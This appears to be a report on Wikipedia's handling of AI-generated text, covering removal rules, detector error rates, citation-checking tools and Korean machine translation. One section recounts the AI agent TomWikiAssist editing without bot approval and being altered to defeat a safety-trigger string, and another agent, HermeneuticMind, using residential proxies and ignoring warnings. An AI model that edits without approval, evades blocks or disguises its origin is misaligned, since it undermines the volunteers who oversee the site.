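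By June 2026 English Wikipedia also had a procedure for cleaning up existing edits by an account that had used AI repeatedly. Under its guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, editors may revert a series of the account's edits without reviewing each one if an administrator has blocked the account for AI use, if its owner has stopped editing, if the owner admits using AI and agrees to the cleanup, or if a noticeboard discussion has approved it. The edits must also match, in timing and pattern, others that editors have judged very likely to be AI-generated. If the owner is appealing a block, editors must wait before reverting the edits.

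Editors can propose deleting a page that the account wrote almost alone. If nobody removes the notice within five days, an uninvolved administrator checks that the case meets the requirements and deletes the page. Wikipedia already had a similar procedure for people who repeatedly copied from copyrighted works. Under both procedures, editors who have found the same fault in many of someone's edits don't have to prove it again for each remaining edit.

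### How editors recognize machine-written text

Most investigations of suspected AI text start with its wording. WikiProject AI Cleanup keeps a field guide called "Signs of AI writing", with examples from real articles. According to *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*, the signs include overuse of "moreover", promotional words like "breathtaking", and curly quotation marks instead of the straight ones editors normally type. Editors can search the whole encyclopedia for such phrases, preferably several at once, because each also appears in ordinary writing.

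The signs of AI-generated text change as companies release new models. According to Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, text that overuses "delve" and "stands as a testament" probably dates from 2023 or early 2024. The guide tells editors to check who added a passage and when before calling it AI-generated. The original edit may contain a chatbot's remarks that someone later removed. Sometimes the later history shows other editors repeatedly correcting false statements in the passage without realizing why there were so many.

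Checking when a passage was written also clears a lot of suspicious text. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so a 2015 passage saying that something "stands as a testament" was written by a person. The cleanup guide warns that searches based on the signs of AI writing find such old passages "startlingly often". This suggests that style-based searches of newer text, where the date can't rule out AI, will also flag many passages written by people.

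Citations are usually better evidence of AI writing than style is, because a person may well overuse "moreover" but rarely invents a journal article by accident. Some chatbots also add a recognizable piece of text to the links they produce, and volunteers have written a script that highlights it. Such a link shows only that the editor got the source from a chatbot, which the guideline allows, but it is a good reason to open the source and read it.

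Fast publication can also suggest that a language model wrote the text, as with the user who created three articles on Albanian history in one day. But some people prepare drafts for weeks and publish them together. The account's other work may help to tell these cases apart. A model is a likely explanation if the account's articles on unrelated subjects all have the same kind of faulty citation. Style isn't evidence of a model if the account's owner already wrote that way in 2015, before models could write such articles.

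Software now does part of this work before an editor sees the text. English Wikipedia added an edit filter for possible AI-generated text in December 2025 and another for citations that may come from a chatbot in September 2026. Since 24 September, the editing software has also warned people who paste in text containing hidden data from a major chatbot. The warning may stop someone who didn't know the rule, but it won't stop anyone who retypes the text.

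### Style, detector scores and wrong accusations

An AI detector is software that estimates whether a passage came from a language model. Detectors and experienced people are both fairly good at this. The cleanup guide cites research in which heavy users of language models correctly identified AI-generated articles about 90% of the time, while people who rarely used them did only slightly better than chance. The guide concludes that an expert who tags ten pages as AI-generated has probably accused one editor falsely.

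That conclusion holds only if about half the pages the expert reads are machine-written. If fewer are, a larger share of the tags will be wrong, as with ClueBot NG's reverts. The table shows this for an expert who reads 1,000 pages and correctly identifies 90% of each kind.

| Machine-written pages among the 1,000 | Correctly tagged | Wrongly tagged | Share of tags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
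| 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 31% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 68% |

Editors who start from a list of suspicious phrases are probably closer to the top row, and those who check every new page are probably closer to the other rows. The best detectors, most of which cost money, are more than 95% accurate according to the guide. If a detector were right about exactly 95% of AI-written pages and 95% of human-written ones, half its flags in the bottom row would still be wrong.

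Commercial services will "humanize" machine-written text to get it past detectors, and writing aids can make a person's text look machine-written. Wikipedia's formatting codes interfere with some detectors. A passage that several people have edited may get a middling score that means very little. A high score is also weaker evidence for an editor's suspicion than it seems, because the detector may be reacting to the same features of style that made the editor suspicious.

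For these reasons the cleanup guide says that a detector score should never be the only evidence against someone. The 2026 guideline says the same about style, since some people write like a language model. Under that guideline, before anyone imposes sanctions, editors should consider whether the text follows the core content policies and what else the person has edited recently. Wikipedia's page on speedy deletion also says that style can't be the only basis for removing a page.

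Editors falsely accused of using a chatbot can't prove that they didn't. They can point to similar writing of their own from before November 2022, or show which page of which source supports each disputed sentence. Blocked editors can appeal, but it is best to write the appeal without a model's help, because administrators are likely to reject one that appears to be AI-generated.

These answers may not be enough. In the online discussion *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, someone who reports 16 years of editing describes being wrongly accused over an article that was mostly their own work. They complained to English Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, the elected panel that handles its most serious disputes, and to the Wikimedia Foundation, but both turned them down. The same person describes a dispute over Fern Cave, a site of cultural importance to the Modoc people of California,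 in which an author had to deny four times that they had used AI. Another editor had put invisible text in the discussion to catch the author using a chatbot to write replies, but it didn't reveal any chatbot use.

This is one side of a continuing dispute, so it can't show how common wrong accusations are. Nobody seems to have published an error rate for G15 deletions or for AI-related blocks. ClueBot NG's operators tested their bot on edits that people had already checked, but a similar test for suspected AI articles would be difficult because there is often no way to be certain whether AI wrote them.

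### How much new text is machine-written

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) made the first careful estimate of how many new Wikipedia articles contain AI-generated text, in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*. They ran two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on about 3,000 English articles created in August 2024. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5, which they could assume people had written. At these thresholds, the detectors flagged over 5% of the new English articles and a smaller share of new articles in German, French and Italian. The flagged articles were typically of lower quality, and many promoted their authors or took one side of a controversy.

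Later estimates using Pangram, another commercial detector, put the share at about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15% to 16% in early 2026. The increase since 2024 is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the detector changed and the newer figures include drafts. Some of the worst machine-written text presumably never gets past the draft stage.

To get from the share of pages that a detector flags to the share that is actually machine-written, one has to allow for both false alarms and misses:

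actual share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (share of machine-written pages caught − false-positive rate)

False positives are human-written pages that the detector flags. The next table applies the formula to 1,000 new pages. The rates in the second and third columns are assumptions, except for the 1% in the first two rows, which Brooks and colleagues set.

| Pages flagged | False-positive rate | Machine-written pages caught | Actual machine-written pages |
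|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 100% | about 40 |
| 50 | 1% | 50% | about 82 |
| 50 | 3% | 100% | about 21 |
| 200 | 1% | 95% | about 202 |
| 200 | 3% | 95% | about 185 |

False positives distort estimates much more when machine-written text is rare. With 50 pages flagged, raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 3% roughly halves the estimated share of machine-written pages. With 200 flagged, a similar change lowers it by less than a tenth. Brooks and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound, which is reasonable if their detectors missed many machine-written pages. If the detectors missed almost none, the true share would have been nearer 4% than 5%.

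The 1% might also have been too low for new articles. Volunteers had usually been editing the older articles for years, while a new one is often a single person's unpolished work. By 2024, people may have picked up some of the phrases that chatbots use often. Either difference could change how often a detector flags human writing, and nobody can measure that on new articles without knowing whether a person wrote them.

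The apparent fall in early 2026 is even harder to interpret. It followed G15 and the short guideline, so the rules may have discouraged people from posting machine-written text. But newer models may write in ways that Pangram detects less often. Suppose that 20% of new pages were machine-written in both periods and that Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. If it detected 95% of the machine-written pages in late 2025 but only 70% in early 2026, the share of new pages it flagged would have fallen from about 20% to about 15%. Lebleu told IEEE Spectrum in October 2026 that it is unknown whether the rules worked or detection got worse.

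Testing Pangram again on text from the latest models would help to distinguish between these explanations, though it would not cover text that people rewrite or run through a "humanizer" to hide their use of AI. In any case, the broad March guideline came too late to explain much of the fall.

### TomWikiAssist

In early March 2026, while editors were still debating how strict their rules should be, a new account called TomWikiAssist began working on articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. The account belonged to an AI agent, a language model with software that lets it carry out a series of actions by itself. According to *TomWikiAssist*, a newsletter article by The Wikipedian, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and a program called OpenClaw. The agent created several articles, including one on Long Bets. The Wikipedian considered that article a competent summary, good enough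 for a casual review but not for an expert one.

Patrollers recognized the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. When a volunteer called SecretSpectre asked about it, the account immediately replied that it was an AI, according to ForkLog. Its user page then displayed a notice that an AI agent ran the account, with a promise to verify everything it added. One editor posted a string of characters known to trigger a safety feature in Claude models, and the agent stopped responding. Lebleu then blocked the account for running a bot without approval.

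Bots have always needed approval on English Wikipedia, which is why ClueBot NG went through a public trial. The block on the agent therefore required neither evidence of a false sentence nor the guideline that editors adopted two weeks later. In a blog post quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I'm Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned*, the agent acknowledged that the block was in line with policy because "I hadn't filed for approval".

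The dispute continued on the account's talk page, which blocked users can normally still edit. Less than a week after the block, Lebleu asked what the agent had been for. The agent gave a long answer that named its alleged operator. An editor tried the string of characters again, but it had no effect, and records on the code-sharing site GitHub showed that the operator had since changed the agent's code. The agent complained about the string and the word "clanker", a slur for robots, citing Wikipedia's rules on civility and harassment. It then lost access to the talk page as well.

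The Wikipedian points out that it was awkward for the agent to name its operator, because English Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing another user's identity. When a program does this, it is unclear who has broken the rule or whether the name is correct. A technology executive named Bryan Jacobs later spoke to Nieman Lab as the agent's operator. According to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*, he did not understand why people were upset and thought the community was refusing to face reality.

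Editors caught this agent within days, largely because it made little effort to hide. On 19 March they reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had edited a range of articles through residential proxies. These proxies make a program's traffic look as if it comes from someone's home. HermeneuticMind ignored warnings until an administrator blocked it. Lebleu worries that an agent can work 24 hours a day and do far more damage than a person with a chatbot. But an agent can also edit at a human pace, as TomWikiAssist did, and editors then can't identify it by its speed or volume.

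Some editors wondered whether TomWikiAssist was a person playing a joke. One replied that it made no practical difference, because they would have to treat a person pretending to be an agent like a real agent. That reasoning works for the bot rule, which concerns how an account behaves. It doesn't help with an agent that behaves like a careful human editor, and another rule about where text comes from wouldn't make such an agent easier to find.

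### Judging text by its origin or by its quality

404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes another argument from the agent's blog, one that many people would make: "The edits cited verifiable sources." On this view, readers lose nothing when a machine writes a sentence that is true, neutral and properly sourced. Wikipedia has always judged its anonymous contributors by what they write instead of who they are. Anyone can check a sentence against its source, but it is often impossible to prove or disprove that the writer used a chatbot.

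The 2026 guideline is also based on quality. It prohibits machine-written text because such text often violates the content policies, so a model that rarely violated them would weaken the case for the rule. Lebleu accepted in 2025 that editors could revisit their decisions as the technology develops. They have had little reason to do so yet, since some leading models still often guess when they do not know a fact.

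The main argument for judging text by its origin is the time it takes to check. If an article has 20 citations and a volunteer needs three minutes for each, checking them takes an hour, though the text may have taken a minute to produce. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal social contract in which editors put real effort into their contributions so that others do not have to clean up after them. An editor who has read the sources has already done this work and can answer questions about them. If the person who submitted the article has read neither it nor its sources, the first volunteer to look at it has to do all the work.

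Knowing whether a language model wrote a text gives volunteers some evidence of how carefully it was checked. The evidence is imperfect, since some people check a model's output carefully and some human writers never open their sources. But volunteers don't have time to examine every article thoroughly, so they need a quicker way to choose which ones to examine. Hannah Clover, Wikimedian of the Year in 2024, also praised the new guideline for being simple and clear, which helps administrators who have many reports to handle.

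Other supporters would want the rule even if models made no mistakes. Barkeep49, an editor who wrote an early essay about the challenges of AI, told Adair that it matters to Wikipedians "that our content be written by humans". David Lovett, a veteran editor, thought the guideline was not strict enough. Another concern is that later models could be trained on Wikipedia articles that contain a model's errors.

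Editors sometimes object to AI text mainly because they would lose control over it. In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation announced a two-week, opt-in trial of AI-generated summaries at the top of articles. Dozens of editors protested, and the Foundation paused the plan a day later. One editor compared the model to a single editor with "known reliability and NPOV [neutral point of view] issues", whose work would go at the top of any article while nobody else could edit it. Better summaries would address only part of that complaint, because editors still couldn't change them. The Foundation has since said that any such feature would need a way for editors to moderate it.

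A rule about a text's origin has the side effect of penalizing candor. TomWikiAssist's disclosure made its case easy to decide. A person who admits using a chatbot can lose a long series of edits, while someone who deletes the telltale phrases may keep theirs. This is a serious weakness in a system that depends on people explaining what they did, and better detectors would only partly reduce it.

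English Wikipedia's rules combine the two approaches. Under presumptive removal, editors use an account's history to decide which text to remove, but any editor can restore a passage by taking responsibility for it. That editor must review the whole passage and its sources, and rewrite whatever does not comply. As the guideline is worded, a passage could return after that check even if a model wrote the first draft. An innocent author who isn't blocked can restore text the same way without proving who wrote it, but must go through every source again.

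## Checking claims against their sources, by people and by machines

An editor who suspects that a language model wrote a passage usually can't prove it, but can read the sources it cites. A sentence may have no citation, cite a source that does not exist, cite a real source about something else, or cite a relevant source that does not say what the sentence claims. In the last two cases, Wikipedia's editors say that the citation fails verification.

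### From a missing footnote to a misleading one

Readers can spot a missing citation without leaving the page. In September 2025, more than 550,000 English Wikipedia articles had at least one statement marked "citation needed", according to *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026). The paper describes software that estimates which other statements need a source in ten language editions.

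A search or two can expose an invented source. Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup gives the example of "Leninist historiography", an entirely AI-written article that listed Russian and Hungarian sources, none of which could be found on Google. One failed search proves little, because an old book may have left no trace online, but a whole list with no results is hard to explain unless the sources were invented.

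Irrelevant sources can be easy to find in bulk. PubMed, a database of medical papers, numbers its entries from 1, and many Wikipedia citations include these numbers. If a person or a program makes up a low number, it will probably lead to a real paper on an unrelated subject. Polygnotus (2026), in *Why is "Trypsin-sensitive photosynthetic activities in chloroplast membranes" cited*, searched Wikipedia for the titles of PubMed's first thousand papers, then had Claude discard the articles where the paper might be relevant. Hundreds remained, including the article on the Arctic char, a fish, which cited "Lorazepam in sexual disorders".

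Polygnotus blamed chatbots, but readers found that two of the citations dated from 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed. An absurd source is therefore good evidence that nobody read it, but weaker evidence that a language model chose it.

The article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*, which cited a French paper on a genus of crabs, shows how an editor can tell these faults apart. The sentence has a footnote, so the citation isn't missing. An editor can find the paper by searching for it, so it isn't invented. But a paper on crabs almost certainly can't support a sentence about the beetle. Even an editor with poor French could work this out, and wouldn't need to check further.

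Suppose instead that the sentence gave the beetle's length and cited a real catalogue of beetles that includes the species. The editor would have to find and read the entry, then look for measurements elsewhere in the book. The editor could stop after finding the length, but would have to check everything that might be relevant to be sure that the catalogue doesn't give it. If it doesn't, the citation fails verification, though the number may still be correct.

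### What Wiki Education found in its own articles

In summer 2025 Wiki Education used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to check all 3,078 articles that people in its programs had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178, or about 6%, none of them written before ChatGPT's release. About half of the organization's staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*.

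The staff had expected invented sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles, about a dozen, had any. An editor who checked only whether the sources existed would have passed the other 93%. More than two thirds of the flagged articles failed verification, meaning that the cited sources did not support the claims. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

Staff moved recent work back to draft pages, cut some articles down to a few lines, and proposed others for deletion. Several of those proposals failed because other Wikipedia editors removed the deletion notices.

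The review had no comparison group, because staff did not check the other 2,900 articles in the same way. People also attach facts to the wrong source, and *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, a log on Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's public task tracker, gives some idea of how often. A researcher there read the sources for 51 claims that people with fewer than ten edits had added to English Wikipedia in December 2025. About 30% of the sources supported the whole claim, 25% supported part of it, and 25% did not support it. The rest were in other languages or no longer readable.

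Chatbots may have written some of the newcomers' claims too, so the sample doesn't measure human work alone. But it makes Wiki Education's two-thirds figure less remarkable, because an article with several claims by newcomers would probably contain at least one bad citation. The finding that nearly every cited sentence failed is much more striking, since more than half of the newcomers' claims had at least partial support.

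Experienced editors also leave some claims unsupported. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues found that about 22% of the claims in the opening sections of the biographies they studied were not supported by the rest of the article, which the opening is supposed to summarize.

### A flag as a reason to check

Wiki Education can use Pangram this way only if the detector rarely flags human writing. Researchers from Princeton, the University of Mississippi and Wiki Education ran Pangram on student edits from 2015 up to the launch of ChatGPT, without giving it any dates, and it labeled all of them human-written. At the September 2026 panel, Ross said Wiki Education's own check of past work found "zero hits from before late 2022".

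That is strong evidence that Pangram rarely flags ordinary human prose by mistake, though it wrongly flagged some bibliographies and outlines, which contain few complete sentences. The test can't show how much machine-written text Pangram misses, and Wiki Education says it has no good way to measure that.

Since mid-2025, Wiki Education has emailed participants when the AI detector Pangram flags their text. According to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the author to confirm each claim by quoting the source paragraph it came from. If the author can do so, the text may return, whatever its Pangram score.

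Wiki Education had expected about 25% of participants to add AI-generated text to articles in fall 2025, but Pangram's alerts indicated that 5% did. The emails and training probably helped, but the forecast was only an extrapolation from earlier trends, and any students who learned to disguise a chatbot's text would also have lowered the count.

### Writing a citation and reading a source

Ross told the panel that today's models often get facts right and can point to useful sources, but usually fail when they must match each claim to the source that supports it. According to Wiki Education, Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, has always found something in his students' flagged text that fails verification. His experience is weaker evidence than it first seems, because someone looking for one unsupported sentence in a long human-written text will often find one too.

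Most existing measurements are of older models. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (November 2026) summarizes several. In 2025, Wu and colleagues tested seven language models and found that 50% to 90% of responses, depending on the model, were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

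A 2026 study by van Dort and Heuss, described in the same paper, suggests a reason. In a model that retrieves documents before it answers, they found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. So a correctly formatted footnote can follow a statement that came from somewhere else, including what the model learned in training.

A model may still be able to compare a claim with a source when it has both texts. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, answer eight questions about journal articles on the physics of clouds and rain. Its accuracy ranged from 86% to 98% against human-checked answers. This task is closer to fact-checking, because the model starts from the source instead of adding one to a finished sentence. A model may therefore be useful for finding bad citations even if it also writes them.

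### Software that searches for mistakes

SIDE, which Fabio Petroni and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to improve Wikipedia's citations automatically. The researchers trained it on featured articles, the small group that editors rate highest. SIDE looked for claims with poor references, then searched the web for better ones. When it was tested on featured articles it had not seen before, nearly half of its first suggestions were references the articles already used, according to Scientific American. When the researchers showed its results to a group of Wikipedia users, 21% preferred SIDE's reference.

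The match with existing footnotes shows that SIDE often chose the same sources as good editors. But the test used the editors' choices as the standard, so it didn't check whether the sources supported the claims.

CLAIRE, a 2025 system from Semnani and colleagues at Stanford, looks for contradictions within Wikipedia instead of opening the cited sources. It takes one fact from an article, retrieves related passages from the rest of the encyclopedia, and uses a language model to judge whether they conflict with it. One such contradiction involved a French nobleman born in 1492. One article said he received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but the summary table in another dated the title to 1492.

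The researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts from English Wikipedia, according to The Signpost. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 as real inconsistencies, so nearly half were false alarms. The confirmed cases are 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points, which implies between 38 million and 122 million inconsistent facts across English Wikipedia. The true number could be higher, since CLAIRE may have missed some. Someone still has to check the sources to find out which of two conflicting statements is wrong, and CLAIRE can't detect an error that every article repeats.

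Experienced editors using CLAIRE found about 65% more inconsistencies in the same time. Full automation worked less well. The best system scored 75.1% on AUROC, where guessing would score 50%. AUROC is the chance that a system rates a randomly chosen inconsistent fact as more suspicious than a randomly chosen consistent one.

### ChatGPT and the featured articles

A general chatbot can also look for errors without any special software. For *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Bayer (2025) asked ChatGPT 5, in "Extended Thinking" mode, to find at least one error in each day's featured article on Wikipedia's main page for 31 days from 5 October 2025. These articles had all passed a review that included accuracy. Bayer, who has edited Wikipedia since 2003, then investigated every alleged error.

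ChatGPT reported 56 errors. Bayer judged 38 of the reports valid (68%) and 13 mistaken, and could not settle four. The last one did not apply. Twenty-eight of the 31 articles had at least one error that Bayer confirmed.

Some of these had lasted for years. In 2020, an apparent vandal had changed the number of floors in 70 Pine Street, a New York skyscraper, to 70, although the article's first paragraph said 67. Another error was only a week old. A copy editor had apparently misread "foul shots" as "four" in an article about a snooker tournament, and changed the text to say that a player had needed four snookers. Bayer also tried one article on German Wikipedia, in which ChatGPT found two figures that had been wrong by a factor of 1,000 for more than 11 years.

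Several false alarms came from the way ChatGPT received the page. It reported blanks where readers see text. It also wrongly flagged a citation for the claim that the video game *Terraria* had sold 64 million copies, in the article on that game, because the source was about a different game, *The Witcher 3*. The source was mainly about that game, but it also gave *Terraria*'s sales in passing.

Other editors praised the experiment but disliked the headline. Wikipedia has more than 6,800 featured articles, and those chosen for the main page are more varied and more recently promoted than the rest. Even if the 31 articles had been a random sample, the true share of featured articles with an error ChatGPT could find might be from about 75% to 97%.

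Bayer was also the only person who judged whether the errors were valid. Another editor, Wehwalt, disagreed about one of them, a statement that two British coins "could not co-exist". Wehwalt thought this was a reasonable way to describe coins that people confused, and rewrote Bayer's correction because it had added a "may have" that expressed more doubt than the source did. Removing that case would lower the count only from 28 articles to 27. The main finding holds up well, and it comes from a model that is now more than a year old.

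### A tool that most often raises false alarms

Alaexis's *AI Source Verification* describes a tool that checks one citation at a time. An editor clicks a footnote, the tool downloads the source, and a language model compares it with the sentence that cites it. Editors can choose Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or a free open model, which is much less accurate. The tool reports whether the source supports the claim fully, partly or not at all, and explains why.

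As of March 2026, Alaexis reported that the tool catches about 70% of unsupported citations and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of good ones. In these tests, only one reference in every 20 to 50 had a real problem, so most of the citations the tool flags are good, as Alaexis warns users.

A tool like this can still save a lot of work. The table shows what it would do with 1,000 citations if it flagged 70% of the bad ones and 15% of the good ones, and if a person took three minutes to check a source and made no mistakes. The first two rows use the ends of Alaexis's range, and the last uses the share of newcomers' claims in the Wikimedia Foundation's sample that had no support.

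| Bad citations among the 1,000 | Caught by the tool | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Minutes per bad citation found, checking only alarms | Minutes per bad citation found, checking everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 147 | 9% | 35 | 150 |
| 50 | 35 | about 143 | 20% | 15 | 60 |
| 250 | 175 | about 113 | 61% | 5 | 12 |

In the top row, more than nine alarms in ten are false, but an editor who checks only the flagged citations finds bad ones about four times as fast as an editor who checks them all. However, the tool misses six of the 20 bad citations. It would do far more harm if a bot deleted every flagged citation before anyone read the sources, because the bot would remove about ten good citations for each bad one.

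The Foundation's researcher also tried gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, on 37 of the newcomers' claims. Its verdicts mostly matched the researcher's on unsupported claims, but it was too strict about supported ones. In one case, it apparently required the source to confirm that the singer Sabrina Carpenter is American. The test was small and used one person's judgments as the standard, and the researcher described the results as initial impressions.

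Deciding how strict a checker should be is hard because most sentences make several claims. One newcomer wrote that Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to join a major label when it signed with A&M Records in 1989. The researcher counted four claims in that sentence and an average of 4.5 in the first 50 sentences. If a source confirms the signing but not the year, an editor might let the sentence stand, while a program that checks each claim would flag it. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) proposes having a language model restate the claim in a standard form before looking for evidence.

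### Books, paywalls and blocked websites

A program can't compare a claim with a source it can't retrieve. In the trial on Wikimedia Phabricator, which began with 300 recent edits, the program could not evaluate about 10% of citations, mostly because they had no web link, and many of these were to books. About 25% more were to websites that blocked the program, and another 10% or so seemed to load but led to a paywall, an abstract or a page the program could not read. Altogether, almost half of the citations never reached the language model.

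The missing half probably contains some of the best sources. Wunsch has noticed that chatbots tend to use free websites over authoritative books and paywalled research when they write, and a chatbot that checks an article has a similar problem. In an article on an ancient siege of Tunis, ChatGPT flagged the date March 237 BC because the Greek historian Polybius, whose text is free online, gives no month. The article cited a 2007 book, which Bayer found did support the date, though more cautiously than the article.

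Hog Farm, an editor who joined the discussion of Bayer's experiment, said that free online sources on the subjects they write about are generally worse than good printed ones. Someone who doesn't know the printed literature might follow a chatbot's advice and replace a correct statement with a wrong one. Alaexis's tool lets an editor paste in text from a book or a paywalled paper, but this solves the problem only for editors who can get the book or paper.

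Wikipedia could avoid some of this trouble by requiring sources that software can open, but it would lose much good scholarship. Its verifiability rule requires sources to be published, but they don't have to be free to read. As a result, a footnote to an obscure book can keep a false statement from being caught for years, as Zhemao's Russian references did.

A source that anyone can open may still be wrong, especially if a language model wrote it. Wikipedia's article on the actor Chris Pratt said that *People* magazine had ranked him second on its 2014 list of the sexiest men alive. The HuffPost article in the footnote supports that, so even a perfect citation checker would have approved the sentence, but *People* seems to have named only a winner.

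### What a check costs

The time it takes to check a claim has little to do with how long it took to write. The article on the red-billed quelea, an African bird, said that people had introduced it to Réunion in 2000. ChatGPT told Bayer that the first documented sighting was in 2002. Bayer checked several French sources and found a colony reported in 2001, so ChatGPT was wrong, but the article might have been wrong too.

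The edit history showed where the date came from. Ten years earlier, someone had written "in 2000-s" without a source, probably meaning the 2000s. Another editor took this for a typo and changed it to "in 2000". Much later, somebody added a citation for the whole section, perhaps without checking that it covered this date. After all this work, Bayer still couldn't say whether 2000 was right.

Language models make this imbalance worse. Wiki Education says its cleanup of 178 articles took far more time than the articles had probably taken to write, and that its staff could have researched and written new ones faster. It doesn't say how many hours the cleanup took, but eight people working full time for a month would have spent about seven hours on each article.

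In December 2025, people made 78,460 edits that added a citation through English Wikipedia's visual editor, one of its two main ways of editing. Checking one citation from each edit would take more than 3,900 hours at three minutes apiece. Software that could read half of the sources would have to assess about one edit a minute, which a computer can easily do. When Alaexis discussed the idea with the Foundation's researcher, the existing tool had 14 active users.

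The Foundation is considering where such a check would help most. It could warn newcomers about a citation before they publish, or show patrollers which edits to look at first. Alaexis was wary of using it as an edit filter, because false alarms could discourage new editors. Patrollers can ignore a bad warning more easily, but if the warnings go to them, they have to read the sources.

When Wiki Education asks authors for quotations, they have to do more of the checking themselves, including any reading that a chatbot let them skip. This works well in a class, where a teacher can insist on an answer. An anonymous editor can ignore the request, although other editors may then remove the text.

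A chatbot might invent the quotations it supplies. But software can search a source for an exact quotation far more reliably than it can judge a paraphrase, as long as it can open the source. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* used quotations this way, checking every one from its AI tools against the original article. If the quotation is there, an editor still has to decide whether it supports the claim, but can read a paragraph instead of a whole paper.

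## Machine translation in Korean, Greenlandic and English Wikipedia

Editors also use language models to translate articles between language editions, and English Wikipedia's guideline still allows this. A translation should be easier to check than an article a chatbot writes from scratch, because someone who knows both languages can compare it with the original. But the software can introduce mistakes, and even a perfect translation repeats any mistakes in the original.

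### A tool built by Korean editors

Korean Wikipedia has about 10% as many articles as English Wikipedia but only about 2.5% as many active contributors, according to an editor whom Song and colleagues interviewed. Each contributor has roughly four times as many articles to look after as one on English Wikipedia. The editor also said that long-time contributors had less time as they reached their thirties and forties, and that sources in Korean were scarce, so translation was one of the few practical ways to add articles.

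Editors had tried Google Translate and later chatbots, but these often mishandled wikitext, the code that produces links, footnotes and summary tables. The Wikimedia Foundation's own translation tool, introduced in 2014, was meant to handle wikitext, but several editors found that it produced poor Korean and worked badly wherever the two editions used different codes.

Wikimedia Korea, a local association that supports the volunteers, funded a new tool called WikiVault. According to Wikipedia's WikiVault page, Ted Yoo, a Korean editor, developed it. Yoo also co-wrote the study by Song and colleagues. WikiVault opened to the public on 25 April 2025, according to grapesurgeon in *WikiProject Korea/WikiVault*.

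An editor picks all or part of an English article. WikiVault tidies the article's wikitext and looks up the Korean counterparts of its links and templates (reusable blocks of page layout). A language model then translates the text into the plain, non-honorific Korean that the encyclopedia uses. WikiVault repairs the code and shows the English and Korean side by side so that the editor can revise the translation before publishing it. The tool can also draft an article on a new subject from web searches, but about 99% of its use has been for translation.

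WikiVault's makers thought people might create articles quickly and leave the cleanup to others, so they added a hurdle by requiring editors to switch the tool on in their settings. The tool displays a notice that "translation results must be reviewed by the user". At Wikimedia Korea's request, it also tags each edit made with WikiVault so that anyone can find these edits later. Editors can get around the tag, but text pasted from an ordinary chatbot has no such tag at all.

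The makers announced the project to the wider community only once people could try it. One person involved had seen how other Wikipedias argued about AI, and expected an earlier announcement to start a long, exhausting debate. They could take the tool down if the response was bad. Korean editors don't need approval to introduce an optional tool like this, whereas ClueBot NG, which edits by itself, had to pass a public trial on English Wikipedia.

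### Fifty-five editors and 7,607 articles

From 1 May 2025 to 23 February 2026, only 55 editors used WikiVault, about 20 of them in an average month. They created 7,607 articles with it, or 11.1% of all new pages. WikiVault edits made up 0.63% of all edits but 27% of the text added to Korean Wikipedia. The average WikiVault edit added about 23,000 bytes of text and code, compared with about 400 for other edits.

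Nearly 80% of these people had made more than 1,000 Wikipedia edits before they first used the tool. One editor finally translated an article that they had intended to work on for two decades. Another took on an article with hundreds of references that was changing so fast that translating it by hand was "practically impossible". The hurdle in the settings may have kept the number of users small, but it did little to limit how much each could publish.

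To see what happened to the new articles, the researchers paired 4,360 of them with articles that nobody had edited with WikiVault. The articles in each pair were from the same week and on the same broad topic, and either both had an English counterpart or neither did. The table shows how the two groups differed.

| Weeks after creation | Chance of losing content that week | Chance of an edit by a person that week | Length |
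|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.65 points higher | 0.80 points higher | 68% longer |
| 1 | 1.97 points higher | 1.95 points lower | 66% longer |
| 2 | 0.28 points higher | 0.71 points higher | 66% longer |
| 12 | 0.02 points higher | 0.07 points higher | 65% longer |

All the differences in length are statistically significant. The only other significant differences are the first two in content loss and the drop in edits in week 1. The articles were much more likely to lose some text in the week they were created, but they received no lasting increase in edits. They must have lost little text, since they were still 65% longer than the others after 12 weeks.

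The 13.65 points can't be read as an error rate, because the measure counts both text removed because somebody found a mistake and text removed by translators who publish first and tidy up later, as one interviewee usually does. Longer articles also have more text to cut. The lack of later edits is hard to interpret too, because good articles and neglected ones both go without edits. The matching also didn't account for who wrote each article. WikiVault's users were mostly experienced, and new articles by experienced editors may attract fewer corrections whatever tool they use.

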